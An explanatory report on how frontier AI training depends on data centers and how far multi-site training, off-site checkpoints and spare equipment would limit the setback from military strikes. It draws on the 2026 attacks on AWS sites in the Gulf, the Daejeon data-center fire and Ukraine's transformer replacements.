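# Multi-site and low-communication AI training as protection against strikes on data centers

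## How a training run depends on its data centers, and what a strike could take away

Multi-site training means training one AI model on chips in several distant data centers at once. Low-communication training methods let those data centers work separately for long stretches and exchange results only occasionally. Companies turned to several sites mainly because it is hard to find enough electricity in one place, but using several sites might also protect a project against attack. Training a leading ("frontier") model occupies very large buildings for weeks or months, and strategists have proposed that rival states could deter one another by threatening to destroy those buildings. Magzimof's *Our first data center security lesson in Israel* reports that Iranian drones already struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates on March 1, 2026. How much dispersal would help depends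 on how heavily the chips in a training run rely on one another.

### The training step

A language model consists of billions of numbers called parameters, and training adjusts them in repeated steps so that the model predicts text well. *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a guide from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, divides each step into three operations. A forward pass runs a batch of text through the model to produce predictions. A backward pass computes the gradient, which gives the direction to change each parameter to reduce the error. An optimizer then makes the change. The usual optimizer, Adam, also keeps two running averages for every parameter, called the optimizer state. A run that lost this state could not simply resume where it left off.

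Recent training runs use batches of 4 to 60 million tokens, where a token is a word or part of one. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained on 14 trillion tokens in batches of about 60 million, which comes to more than 230,000 steps at one batch per step. Each step starts from the parameters that the previous step produced, so the steps must run in sequence however much hardware is available, and only the work within a step can be divided among machines.

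One chip could not do that work even slowly, because the model does not fit in its memory. In the common number formats, parameters, gradients and optimizer state together take 16 bytes per parameter. By Hugging Face's figures, a model with 405 billion parameters therefore needs 6,480 gigabytes of memory. The Nvidia H100, a widely used accelerator (a chip specialized for AI computation), has 80 gigabytes, so it takes 81 of them just to hold the model. Finishing the training within weeks takes thousands. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one stage of training that took four weeks on about 10,500 GPUs, the most common kind of accelerator. The largest runs use 100,000 or more.

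### Data parallelism, the all-reduce and the cost of one failure

In data parallelism, engineers divide the chips into groups and give each group a complete copy of the model and a different share of the batch. A group may contain thousands of chips that split the copy among them. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a test, mostly by engineers at Meta, that ran twelve copies of a model with several trillion parameters, each on 8,192 GPUs.

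Because the groups see different text, they arrive at different gradients. If each applied its own, the copies would drift apart. So before the optimizer acts, the groups average their gradients. With N groups, and g₁ to g_N standing for their gradients, the average is

ḡ = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N

and every group applies the same ḡ, which keeps the copies identical. The operation that computes the average and delivers it to everyone is the all-reduce.

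A common way to sum the gradients is to arrange the N participants in a ring and divide each one's gradient into N portions. Each participant sends one portion to its right-hand neighbor, which adds its own values for that portion and passes the sum along. After N − 1 hops, each participant holds the finished total for one portion. Another N − 1 hops distribute the finished portions to everyone. With twelve participants, this takes 22 hops, and each participant sends nearly twice the size of the gradient.

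The ring cannot work around a missing member. Ordinary data parallelism needs all N gradients to arrive (*SPARe*, 2026), so losing any one group interrupts it, and one failed server typically takes down its whole group. In *FailBench*, Aljbab and Barrak (2026) deliberately killed single workers under different ways of dividing up the work, and six setups, including the ring, halted completely. They had only eight GPUs, so the pattern of halting carries over to large runs but the timings do not. Servers whose network connection has merely degraded can also hold back the entire ring, a problem that *Don't Let a Few Network Failures Slow the Entire AllReduce* (2026) addresses.

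Training runs usually recover from failures with a checkpoint, a saved copy of the parameters, the optimizer state and the position in the training data. Engineers replace the broken part, load the last checkpoint and repeat the work done since it was saved. At small scale this takes little time. At 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues put the interval between failures at 18 minutes and the restart at up to 10, including about 200 seconds to re-establish the network connections. A 10-minute restart leaves 8 useful minutes in every 18, or 44 percent.

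Their answer was to let a copy drop out. When a chip fails, only its group of 8,192 goes offline, and the other eleven copies average their gradients without it until it returns. Everyone now stalls for 3 minutes instead of 10, and for the remaining 7 minutes of the repair the run continues at eleven-twelfths of its speed:

(8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18 ≈ 80 percent

Elasticity is the ability to continue on fewer chips and take them back later. It matters for strikes because software that can keep running without one copy in twelve might also keep running without a whole site. The test was much milder than the loss of a site. The engineers removed one copy and then brought it back, and all twelve copies were in four neighboring buildings.

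Goodput, the share of allocated chip time that goes into useful training steps, is a general measure of these losses. The 44 and 80 percent above are estimates of goodput. Salpekar and colleagues achieved a goodput of 95 to 97 percent on a regular job with about 32,000 GPUs, so the losses grow steeply with scale even without an attack.

### Bandwidth and latency

The distance between data centers affects training through the network that connects them. Bandwidth is the amount of data a link carries per second, and latency is the delay before the data arrives. They affect different parts of training.

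Take a model of 400 billion parameters whose gradient uses 2 bytes for each, or 800 gigabytes. Austin, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, give the time for an all-reduce as roughly twice the number of bytes divided by the bandwidth. Suppose every copy sits at its own site:

| Connection of each site | Data per second | Time for one all-reduce |
|---|---|---|
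| 10 terabits per second | 1,250 gigabytes | about 1.3 seconds |
| 100 gigabits per second | 12.5 gigabytes | about 2 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second (a fast home line) | 0.125 gigabytes | about 3.6 hours |

A step in the Meta test took about 20 seconds. A 1.3-second exchange adds no time to that, because the chips can send the gradients of some layers while still computing others. A two-minute exchange makes every step six times as long. With the home line, the 230,000 steps of a DeepSeek-sized run would take more than 90 years. Low-communication methods are designed to avoid these delays by exchanging less often or in smaller pieces.

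Latency hardly matters between copies of the model. Light in a glass fiber covers 1,000 kilometers in about 5 milliseconds, so even 22 hops of that length add only about a tenth of a second. Latency matters a great deal inside a copy, where chips that share a layer must swap results before the next calculation can begin. Austin and colleagues count four such exchanges per layer, two on the forward pass and two on the backward pass. For a model of 100 layers, a 5-millisecond delay per exchange would add 2 seconds to each forward-and-backward pass, and one training step can contain many of these.

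Nearly all large systems therefore keep each copy of the model together and send only gradients between copies. In Meta's network, a message between buildings took 30 times as long as one within a rack, so Salpekar and colleagues confined each copy to a single building. This complicates protection against strikes, because the natural unit to place at another site is a complete copy, which needs thousands of chips and is itself a large installation.

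### Three ways to arrange the machines

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, sort training runs by how many places house the chips and how many parties supply them. Policy debates often conflate these cases, though they differ a good deal in what an attacker would face.

The simplest arrangement is one campus under one operator. Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, is an example. Everything described so far works best in this arrangement, but one strike could end the whole training run. The same is true of several buildings standing side by side, so "site" below means a data center or campus that one strike could disable as a whole.

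An operator can also join several distant sites into one run. OpenAI did this for GPT-4.5 and Google for Gemini 1.5, though neither has published the distances. Kryś and colleagues trace the practice to electricity demand, citing projections that the largest runs, which already drew well over 100 megawatts in 2025, will need 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. Military planners did not choose these layouts, and an operator worried only about power has little reason to prepare for the loss of a site. Whether a run would survive that loss depends on its software and on where its checkpoints are stored.

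Finally, many owners can pool their machines over the internet, as they did for INTELLECT-1, a model of about 10 billion parameters that the startup Prime Intellect trained on GPUs on different continents. The participants synchronized once every 38 minutes. Machines routinely leave such a network, so its designers make sure that the remaining machines can reorganize and that newcomers can fetch the current state from their peers. *Agora* (2026) tested one such system by making contributors vanish or hang in the middle of an all-reduce, and found that training slowed, and could stall altogether, once a large fraction of the exchanges failed. The models trained this way are also far smaller than frontier models, and the method's resilience to strikes has little strategic value if it cannot produce a model important enough to be a target.

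### The threat

Strikes on data centers became a more urgent question in 2025, when Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name refers to mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side can strike first without risking its own destruction. They argue that a state that sees a rival seeking dominance through AI will sabotage the project before it succeeds, either through covert operations that degrade the training run or, in the extreme case, by physically damaging the data centers. If every state expects this, none has much to gain from racing for a monopoly. They think this situation is already taking shape, and to keep it stable they recommend communicating the steps of escalation clearly, being open about what data centers are used for, and building them far from cities.

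The argument rests on attack being easier than defense. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think protecting the infrastructure is infeasible because it is expensive, exposed, and slow to replace, and because an attacker can choose among many methods. For example, shielding the buildings against missiles does not stop an attacker from corrupting the training run.

These reasons are strongest for a single campus. Dispersal lowers the share of the project that any one building holds, though it does not make a building cheaper or harder to hit. Whether that is enough to defeat sabotage is in dispute. For MAIM to work, an explosion has to delay the rival long enough to matter.

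### What a strike takes away

A strike can destroy the model or the capacity to train it, and the model is much easier to protect. To resume a run, an operator needs the full-precision parameters and the optimizer state, which together take about 12 bytes per parameter. For 405 billion parameters that is just under 5 terabytes, which fits on a few ordinary disks. Operators can therefore save the model at very little cost by copying checkpoints to a place the same strike would not reach (off-site replication). There is no comparably cheap way to protect the capacity, which consists of thousands of accelerators and their network, power and cooling. An operator whose only campus burns down may still have the half-trained model but nowhere to continue training it.

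The delay to the run's completion, its setback, then has three parts.

After a failure, a training run has to repeat the work done since its last surviving checkpoint, which is ordinarily a matter of minutes. *Checkmate* (2025) calculates that a failure during the training of Meta's Llama 3, with 16,000 GPUs and a checkpoint every 30 minutes, wasted 4,096 GPU-hours on average, or about 15 minutes of the whole cluster's time. But ordinary failures leave the storage intact, and a strike may not. Many systems keep their fastest backup in the memory of a neighboring server. Aljbab and Barrak could restore a small model from such a backup in about 17 milliseconds, but a strike that destroys the server will very likely destroy its neighbor too. If every checkpoint was on the campus and the strike destroys them all, the developer loses the entire run to date.

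The operator also loses the time from the strike until training resumes at any site. *GoCkpt* (2025) similarly divides the overhead of routine interruptions into saving checkpoints, redoing lost work and loading the saved state. Loading takes minutes, but after a strike the operator may also have to find chips to train on, which can take far longer.

The last part is slower progress on the remaining chips. If a fraction f of the capacity survives and full capacity returns after T days, the run loses (1 − f) × T days. This assumes that speed falls in proportion to the chips lost, as it did in the Meta test, where each of the eleven remaining copies worked as fast as before. Losing copies does not seem to reduce the model's quality either. In smaller trials on 256 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues removed up to three copies at once for 4,000 steps at a time and could not distinguish the final result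 from that of an undisturbed run, although they concede that repeating the comparison at full scale would be too expensive for anyone.

Suppose a 90-day run on four equal sites loses one of them on day 30. A 20-minute-old checkpoint survives at another location, the other three sites resume after a day, and no replacement arrives. The remaining 60 days of work now take 80, so the run finishes about 21 days late, 20 of them because of the missing chips. If all the chips had been on one campus, the checkpoint would still have survived elsewhere, but training could not resume until the operator found or built another site. If the checkpoint had been stored on that campus too, the first 30 days of work would also be lost.

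## The Amazon data centers hit in the 2026 Iran war

In 2026 Iran repeatedly attacked data centers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the division of Amazon that rents out computing and storage. The United States and Israel began striking Iran in February, and Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American bases. *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), a CNN article reprinted by Egypt Independent, reports that by early August Iran and the United States had between them attacked at least five data centers in the region, one of them in Iran.

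The AWS sites ran ordinary cloud services such as banking, payments and food delivery. No frontier training run is known to have stopped because of the attacks, so they don't provide a direct measure of how far a strike would set back training. The attacks are still evidence of how long a damaged site stays out of service and which copies of data survive.

### Regions and availability zones

AWS groups its data centers into regions, here the UAE and Bahrain, and divides each region into availability zones. A zone is one or more data centers with their own power and network connections, so it roughly corresponds to one site. Fortune (2026) reports that a region has at least three zones, all within 100 kilometers of one another.

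The zones are close enough to keep each other's data up to date almost instantly, with a latency of only about half a millisecond, but far enough apart that a burning building in one does not threaten the next. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the zones back one another up against local failures such as fires and power cuts. Customers who want a copy farther away have to arrange it themselves.

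The protection depends on zones failing independently. Suppose each of three zones has a 1 percent chance of a long outage in any year. If the chances are independent, the probability that two or more fail in the same year is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or about once in 3,400 years. An enemy ruins this calculation, because a country that can send a drone to one zone can usually send another to a zone 50 kilometers away.

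### The first two days

AWS described the attacks on its public status page, and outage-tracking services kept copies. IsDown's *Increased Error Rates* (2026) has the updates for the UAE. At about 4:30 p.m. local time on March 1, "objects" struck a data center there and started a fire. The fire department cut the power to the building, including its generators.

The design mostly worked with one zone down. S3, the main AWS storage service, ran normally, and AWS said that customers who ran their applications in several zones were unaffected. Some other customers could not move their network addresses from failed machines to working ones until AWS changed its software, more than 13 hours after the strike. Demand rose in the two remaining zones, and customers waited longer for new machines or had to accept a different type.

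About 17 hours after the first strike, a second UAE zone failed. A zone in Bahrain failed at almost the same time. The first Bahrain notice, preserved in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), came three minutes before the notice for the second UAE zone. The gap between the two UAE failures separates the effect of losing one zone from the effect of losing two, although TeleGeography calls the losses simultaneous.

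Losing a second zone was much worse. AWS had designed S3 to survive the complete loss of one zone, and with two down, customers often could not store or retrieve data. The web console and command-line tools they use to control their machines also broke. Machines in the third zone kept running, but for a time customers could not start new ones anywhere in the region.

A multi-site training run could fail in the same way. If the software that schedules jobs, checks credentials and locates checkpoints runs at only one site, a strike there could leave the other sites with thousands of working chips and no way to restart the run. Dispersing the chips therefore helps only if the surviving chips can be managed without the lost site.

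By March 3 AWS had modified S3 so that customers could store new data and read it back. Its engineers had taken about 31 hours from the failure of the second zone to restore part of the service. Software changes could not restore access to much of the older data, which existed only on disks without power, and AWS said that full access depended on restoring the damaged buildings.

### Damage short of destruction

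AWS first attributed the outages to drones in a statement that Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported on March 3. Drones had directly struck two facilities in the UAE, and another had landed near one in Bahrain. The strikes damaged the buildings' structure and disrupted their power supply. In some cases, firefighting also caused water damage.

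An attacker can do all of this without hitting many servers. The near miss in Bahrain took a zone offline, and in the UAE firefighters cut the power, which stopped machines that the drone had missed. Before restarting, AWS had to repair the power and cooling systems, coordinate with local authorities and make sure the buildings were safe for its staff.

AWS has not said how many servers burned, got wet or only lost power, so outsiders cannot tell how much equipment was salvageable. The distinction matters less for a training run, because an intact chip in a building without power or cooling adds no capacity until someone repairs the building or moves the chip.

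The expected repair time also kept growing. The estimates below come from the copies of the status page, the April update as quoted by the technology news site Tom's Hardware, and Markovic (2026), *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*.

| Date | What AWS told customers to expect |
|---|---|
| March 1 | Recovery of the first UAE zone in several hours |
| March 2 | At least a day for the damaged zones in both countries |
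| March 3 | A "prolonged" recovery |
| April 30 | Several months of repairs |
| September 15 | Some data permanently lost; more news on the UAE "in the coming months" and on Bahrain in early 2027 |

Some of this growth reflects new attacks, and the first estimate came before AWS had power in the building or knew the full extent of the damage. But an operator deciding whether to wait or to move a training run would have had only those early estimates. By September 15, 198 days had passed since the first strike. An operator who had waited to resume a 90-day run at the same site would have lost more than twice the run's planned length, and the site still had no reopening date.

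### The later attacks

Bahrain suffered most of the later attacks. In late March, Amazon confirmed that drone activity had disrupted the region, for the second time that month according to eWeek's *Iran Conflict Escalation Disrupts Amazon's Middle East Cloud Operations*. At the start of April, Bahrain's interior ministry said that crews were fighting a fire at a company's facility after an Iranian strike, but did not name the company. According to DigiBanglaTech's *AWS Infrastructure Hit* (2026), the Financial Times identified the damaged infrastructure as Amazon's. Amazon declined to comment on any specific strike.

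In an internal memo reported on April 3 by the newsletter Big Technology (Kantrowitz, 2026), Amazon called one zone in Dubai and one in Bahrain "hard down" and said it expected both to be unavailable for an extended period. It told employees to give the two regions lower priority and free up what capacity they could for customers. A second Bahrain zone failed that month, which took the whole region offline, according to Markovic. On April 30, AWS said it had suspended billing while it worked on repairs.

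The evidence for the July attacks is more mixed. On July 21, weeks after the United States and Iran agreed to a ceasefire, Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps said it had used cruise missiles to destroy Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain. BTW Media noted that Amazon, Bahrain and the United States had not confirmed the attack, and that the AWS status page showed no new effects.

Bloomberg later found damage at two Amazon data centers in Bahrain in images from the European Space Agency's Sentinel-2 satellites, according to OODA Loop's *Amazon Data Centers Hit in Iran Strikes, Satellite Images Show*. ICT Business adds that Armed Conflict Location and Event Data, a nonprofit conflict monitor, recorded three attacks on the two sites between July 18 and July 24. Missiles therefore very likely hit the sites, but the claim that the sites were destroyed comes from Iran. The images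 had fairly low resolution, and it is hard to judge the state of the equipment inside from damage visible from orbit.

The missiles could interrupt very little by then, because Amazon had moved its operations off the Bahrain site in early April, according to *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles* (Morales, 2026). AWS has not said whether the attacks of March, April or July made any customer data still on the disks unrecoverable. The outcome in Bahrain resulted from a campaign lasting more than four months rather than a single strike. Repeated attacks also complicate any estimate of repair time, since an attacker who can return during the repairs can keep extending them.

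### One lost zone and one lost region

On September 15, AWS announced that in the UAE it could not recover data and other resources that customers had kept only in the zone struck on March 1. It was still working on the other two zones. The full statement, reproduced in StatusGator's *Monitoring Dashboard*, lists both as affected, although one had been operating normally in early March.

AWS could not restore anything that customers had kept only in its Bahrain region. The damage there spread across several zones and exceeded what AWS designed its multi-zone services to withstand, as InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reports. AWS said it could not restart several sites in Bahrain and one in the UAE, according to Arab News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers* (2026).

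Customers who had kept copies in more than one zone therefore fared very differently in the two regions. A customer in the UAE with copies in two zones still had at least one in a zone that AWS was trying to recover, while a customer in Bahrain with a copy in every zone had lost them all. A copy in another region was safe in both cases, so off-site copies of a training checkpoint would have to be kept in another region. A second building in the same metropolitan area protects against an electrical fire but may well be within reach of the same attack.

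AWS said in a statement that most customers had resumed operations in other regions, either by restoring backups or by copying data that they could still reach (quoted in Haranas, 2026, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). It gave no figures, so some customers could have suffered large losses.

Some customers had time to save their data after the first failures, especially in Bahrain. Only one zone there failed on March 2, and the second did not fail until April. By March 3, AWS was urging customers to copy their data to another region, suggesting the United States, Europe or Asia Pacific. Customers who did so in those weeks could save data they had not backed up before the war. Those who relied on the early estimate of a one-day repair may have missed their chance. Similarly, a training operator whose first site has just come under attack would have reason to send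 a checkpoint abroad immediately, even if the run was still going.

The customers' experience is a poor guide to how quickly an operator could find new capacity for a training run. A payment service may need a few dozen ordinary servers, which almost any cloud region can supply. But a frontier run needs at least thousands of accelerators joined by a fast network, and an operator is unlikely to find that many idle. Even the modest rise in demand after the first UAE strike caused delays in the neighboring zones. If no suitable cluster is free, the length of the stoppage depends on how soon the operator can obtain chips and electrical equipment for a new one.

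Copying data, however, would be easier for a training operator than it was for Amazon's customers, because the operator has only checkpoints to copy. Thousands of customers had to find and copy many kinds of databases, some of them while the systems holding them were failing.

A 5-gigawatt data center complex in the UAE may eventually provide a more direct test. OpenAI had planned to take about a fifth of it, but *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* (Tom's Hardware) reported in mid-September that no one had yet signed a lease.

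### The Daejeon fire

An accident in South Korea half a year earlier had shown how a well-equipped organization can end up with only one copy of its data. On September 26, 2025, a battery fire broke out at the National Information Resources Service in Daejeon, a data center that runs computer systems for the South Korean government. The fire destroyed 96 systems, according to the interior ministry. The cooling also failed, so officials shut down all the systems at the center to keep the remaining machines from overheating. They first counted 647 systems and later corrected the total to 709.

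Most of the systems that stopped had therefore not burned. In the UAE, too, a power cut stopped machines that the drone had missed, though AWS has not said how many. The South Korean government had most of its systems running again by early November, about six weeks after the fire. No one was attacking the center during the repairs, and the government could move some of the destroyed systems to a sister center in Daegu.

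The permanently lost data was in G-Drive, an online storage system where about 125,000 officials kept their working files. It held 858 terabytes and had no backup outside the center. The ministry that manages the civil service had required its staff to keep all their work in G-Drive and suffered especially heavy losses. Agencies that used G-Drive less lost less data. Finished documents also went into a separate records system, which limited the loss.

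Officials said that G-Drive, which lost 858 terabytes in the Daejeon fire, was too large to back up. A 100-gigabit-per-second link could transfer that much data in about 19 hours, so their judgment was about cost and the type of storage. Size would be an even weaker reason not to back up a training run, since a checkpoint of a 405-billion-parameter model is less than 1/170 as large.

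## Rebuilding a destroyed site: chips, transformers and power

AWS still had no reopening date 198 days after the first drone strike, even though its buildings held ordinary servers. A frontier training site would have far more to replace. A site that draws one gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, can run about 370,000 GPUs in 5,100 racks, based on figures in *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. The racks cost about $15 billion and the buildings about $9 billion. Epoch AI expected five sites of at least this size, each with a different operator, to come online in 2026, according to Quartz (2026).

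No one has destroyed such a site, so an estimate of the rebuilding time has to start from the delivery times of the parts.

### What the operator would have to order

Accelerators come with their fastest memory attached, so a shortage of either delays both. They also need a network, cooling and a building. Large power transformers reduce the grid's high voltage to a level the site can distribute. Switchgear and circuit breakers direct the power and cut it off when something fails. Some sites also generate their own electricity with gas turbines.

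The table below shows how long a new order takes. The chip figures come from TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Cuts RTX 50-Series Supply as RTX 60-Series Faces Possible Delay*, and the construction times from Epoch AI's notes on build speeds and its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. The transformer figures come from Tuddenham's *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion* (2026) and ESS News' *US transformer market faces severe supply constraints* (2026). The switchgear figures come from Wood Mackenzie's *Mind the gap*, the circuit breaker figures from Cobb County Courier's *Supply-chain delays, rising equipment prices threaten electricity grid*, and the turbine figures from Jaffe (2026).

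| Item | Time to delivery or completion | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 accelerators | 26 to 40 weeks | TechPowerUp, November 2026 |
| Nvidia GB300 accelerators, sold as complete racks | 14 to 26 weeks | TechPowerUp, November 2026 |
| Interior fittings, racks and network | About 150 days after the roof is finished | Epoch AI |
| Whole site, from the start of construction to one gigawatt | 1 to 3.6 years | Epoch AI |
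| Large power transformers | More than 2 years, and up to 4 for high-capacity units | Tuddenham, November 2026; ESS News, May 2026 |
| Switchgear | 44 weeks on average | Wood Mackenzie, second quarter of 2025 |
| High-voltage circuit breakers | About 151 weeks | Cobb County Courier |
| Large gas turbines from GE Vernova | 2031 | Jaffe, August 2026 |

Epoch AI has no separate figure for cooling, but it counts a site as operating only once its cooling is in place, even if that takes longer than 150 days.

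Faisal (2026) notes in *Nvidia B300 Orders Now Face Waits of Up to 40 Weeks* that the chip figures come from unnamed suppliers and that Nvidia has not published its own. Faisal adds that orders already in the queue are mostly shipping on schedule. A company with several sites under construction could therefore get chips for the damaged site sooner than the table suggests by diverting those meant for another.

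Nvidia's revenue reached $96.2 billion in a single quarter (Martin 2026, *What Nvidia's Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania*). At that rate, $15 billion of racks is about two weeks of sales, so production capacity is not the main obstacle to replacing chips. But Nvidia expects supply to fall roughly $100 billion short of demand next year, so serving the operator of a destroyed site first would make other customers wait longer.

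### Why transformers and turbines take so long

Manufacturers have to design, test and certify each large transformer individually, so they cannot mass-produce them. A finished unit often weighs 100 to 400 tons, and the United States has only about 10 railcars suitable for the heaviest loads. The Department of Energy says transport alone can add months. The core requires a special steel that only one American mill makes (Fortune, *America's grid upgrade hinges on a 400-ton machine designed in the 1800s*, 2026).

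Four years ago, a transformer took only about six months to arrive, so most of today's wait is presumably time in the queue. Demand for substation transformers has more than doubled since 2019, according to Power Magazine, and demand for the transformers that connect power plants to the grid has grown even faster.

A rich buyer may be able to skip much of this queue. Yury Dvorkin of Johns Hopkins University, who studied the shortage with Boyu Yao, expects transformers to "first be delivered to whoever can pay the highest premium." A company that has just lost a $24 billion site can outbid most utilities. A government could also order factories to serve the company first.

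War could make the transformer shortage worse. If demand stays high, Dvorkin and Yao expect the United States to be almost 15 percent short of transformers over the next four years. When they modeled a trade disruption that cut materials from unstable trading partners by up to 70 percent, the shortage grew to about 25 percent. A strike on a data center could easily coincide with such a disruption.

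The operator might also avoid the scarcest transformers by using a larger number of smaller ones. Walton (2026) reports in *Hitachi to double US production of small and medium-sized power transformers* that Hitachi is building a factory in Mississippi for transformers of up to 160 megavolt-amperes and 230 kilovolts. Seven of the largest could together carry about a gigawatt, although the operator would want spares and would need a grid connection at a suitable voltage.

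Gas turbines are harder to get. According to Turbomachinery Magazine (2026), GE Vernova, one of three large manufacturers, had firm orders for 53 gigawatts in July 2026, and customers had reserved production slots for another 63. The company expected to reach an output of 20 gigawatts a year in the third quarter and plans to reach 24 in 2028 and 30 in 2030. At those rates, it will need until early 2031 to build the 116 gigawatts already ordered or reserved. Siemens Energy has a backlog of 69 gigawatts and Mitsubishi one of 35. Siemens customers are willing to pay extra for faster delivery, according to S&P Global, so money may help here too, but many competing buyers are also building data centers and can pay as much.

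### The slowest item sets the date

The operator can order everything on the same day, and the work can largely proceed in parallel. Suppose that installing the chips takes a month after delivery, and that transporting, installing and testing the electrical equipment takes three. The rebuilding time in months is then roughly

T = max(chips + 1, construction, electrical equipment + 3)

At a site that has lost everything, replacing the chips takes 7 to 10 months and construction takes 12 to 43 months. Replacing the transformers takes 27 to 51 months if delivery takes two to four years, so they usually determine when the site is rebuilt.

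If the substation survives, construction becomes the slowest part of rebuilding. Even the longest wait for B300s is shorter than the fastest gigawatt build that Epoch AI tracks, so the chips would arrive before the building was finished.

If the chips survive but the transformers do not, rebuilding takes almost as long as if both were destroyed. The operator saves $15 billion but has hundreds of thousands of working accelerators without power, and would do better to move them to another building that already has electricity.

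A site that depends on its own gas turbines could take even longer to rebuild than one that has lost its transformers. Few operators would wait until 2031 for new turbines, so most would probably look for grid power or used turbines instead.

An operator that rebuilds on the same land may keep the site's existing grid connection, provided that the power lines survive and the utility does not give the capacity to someone else. A new site would have to generate its own power or request a connection, and in the United States a request for more than 200 megawatts takes over 55 months to process, according to Epoch AI. The operator therefore has a reason to rebuild in the same place, even though an enemy has already shown it can hit the site.

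### A very fast build: Colossus

Colossus, xAI's cluster in Memphis, shows how fast construction can go when nearly everything is available. Elon Musk announced in September 2024 that 100,000 H100s had come online in 122 days (Fortune, 2024). Training began 19 days after the first rack arrived, according to Nvidia figures quoted by Lockwood. xAI then doubled the cluster in about 92 more days, according to Data Center Frontier's *xAI's AI Factories*. Comparable clusters from Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI took around 15 months, according to an estimate in Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*.

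The start date of the 122 days is unclear. Counting back from Musk's announcement gives early May, but Fortune dates the choice of the site to June. Either way, xAI had advantages that the owner of a destroyed site would lack. It moved into an empty factory, so it did not have to construct a building. Its chips arrived within the 122 days (about 17 weeks), which is less than today's shortest wait for a B300. It also ran the first stages on generators instead of waiting for the grid.

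The first stage of Colossus was also much smaller than a gigawatt. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) puts the cluster at about 300 megawatts once it had grown to roughly 230,000 GPUs, so the first 100,000 probably drew less than 150 megawatts. The fastest case for a full gigawatt is xAI's next site, Colossus 2, which Epoch AI projected would take 12 months. Bisnow reports that the site's first 200 megawatts took six months.

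Four months is therefore a reasonable lower limit for moving surviving chips into an empty building that has power, but it is much too short to rebuild a whole gigawatt site.

### Replacing transformers under attack: Ukraine

Ukraine has had to replace transformers faster and more often than any ordinary utility would. By June 2023, Russian attacks had damaged or destroyed 42 of Ukraine's 94 high-voltage transformers, according to UNDP, the United Nations' development agency.

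Ukraine needs about a year to get a new high-voltage transformer manufactured and delivered, RBC-Ukraine reported, citing Ukrenergo, the national grid operator. Switchgear Magazine's *Ukraine requires millions for grid repairs* compares this with six to eight months in peacetime. Ukrenergo's head, Vitaliy Zaichenko, said in the Kyiv Independent's *Destroy. Fix. Repeat* (2025) that 750-kilovolt equipment takes up to a year to produce, while lower-voltage equipment takes no more than three months.

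A year is less than half the usual wait in the United States. Some manufacturers may have put Ukraine ahead of other customers, which would suggest that a buyer with an urgent need and powerful backers can skip part of the queue.

Replacing a destroyed transformer is much faster with a compatible spare. In 2023 Ukraine ordered about 100 new transformers, half of them from abroad, and planned to keep the foreign ones in Poland and Romania until it needed them, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine to order 100 transformers to bolster energy infrastructure* (2023). It also had retired units that engineers could reconnect. Russia disrupted the domestic half of the plan by striking the factories. The energy company DTEK later proposed storing new equipment in a warehouse outside the country, and expected that it could be delivered within one or two weeks of an attack.

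Donors from more than 30 countries have sent over €1 billion in equipment, and deliveries continue. In August 2026, Ukraine's energy ministry sent transformers from a company in North Macedonia to Kharkiv and Zaporizhzhia, two regions under regular attack (Ministry of Energy of Ukraine, *Kharkiv and Zaporizhzhia regions receive power transformers*, 2026).

Much of the equipment donors have does not fit Ukraine's grid, which runs at 330 and 750 kilovolts. These voltages are uncommon in the rest of Europe, and DTEK had to refuse two Swiss transformers worth $10 million each. By November 2025, Ukrenergo had used nearly all the suitable second-hand equipment it could find. Some countries had also become reluctant to give more because they feared attacks on their own grids. Spares can therefore make the first repairs much faster, but they help very little after many repeated strikes.

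An AI company could avoid the wait for new transformers, the slowest item in the rebuilding schedule, by storing compatible spares at another location before an attack. Eight spares at $10 million each would cost $80 million, about a third of one percent of the price of a gigawatt site. Dvorkin and Yao recommend more standardized designs so that one transformer can replace another, which would also let several companies share a stockpile.

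### Moving the run to chips already in use

The operator does not have to wait for the site to be rebuilt if it can continue the run on other chips. If a checkpoint survives elsewhere, the operator can copy it to those chips quickly, but engineers would also have to clear other work from the machines, adapt the software to a different layout and test it. This work might take one to four weeks. xAI took 19 days at Colossus, including installing the hardware.

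Renting replacements on the open market would not be enough. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, projects of up to $30 million can rent chips with almost no wait. The lost racks cost 500 times that amount. Because demand for chips far exceeds supply, most of the replacements would have to be diverted from other valued work.

A large company would first reassign chips at its other sites. Suppose it loses a 1-gigawatt campus and has 2 gigawatts elsewhere, which it uses to serve customers, run experiments and develop other models. If it can interrupt a quarter to a half of that work, it recovers 0.5 to 1 gigawatt, or half to all of the lost capacity. Companies do not publish how much of their computing they could interrupt, so this is only an illustration. A company whose destroyed campus held most of its chips would recover much less.

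The company would probably pause experiments first, because doing so breaks no promise to customers. But it also uses experiments to prepare its next model, so continuing the attacked project this way would set back its successor. Taking chips from paying customers would cost money immediately. At an assumed price of $4 per GPU-hour, diverting 370,000 GPUs would cost the company about $1.1 billion a month in revenue.

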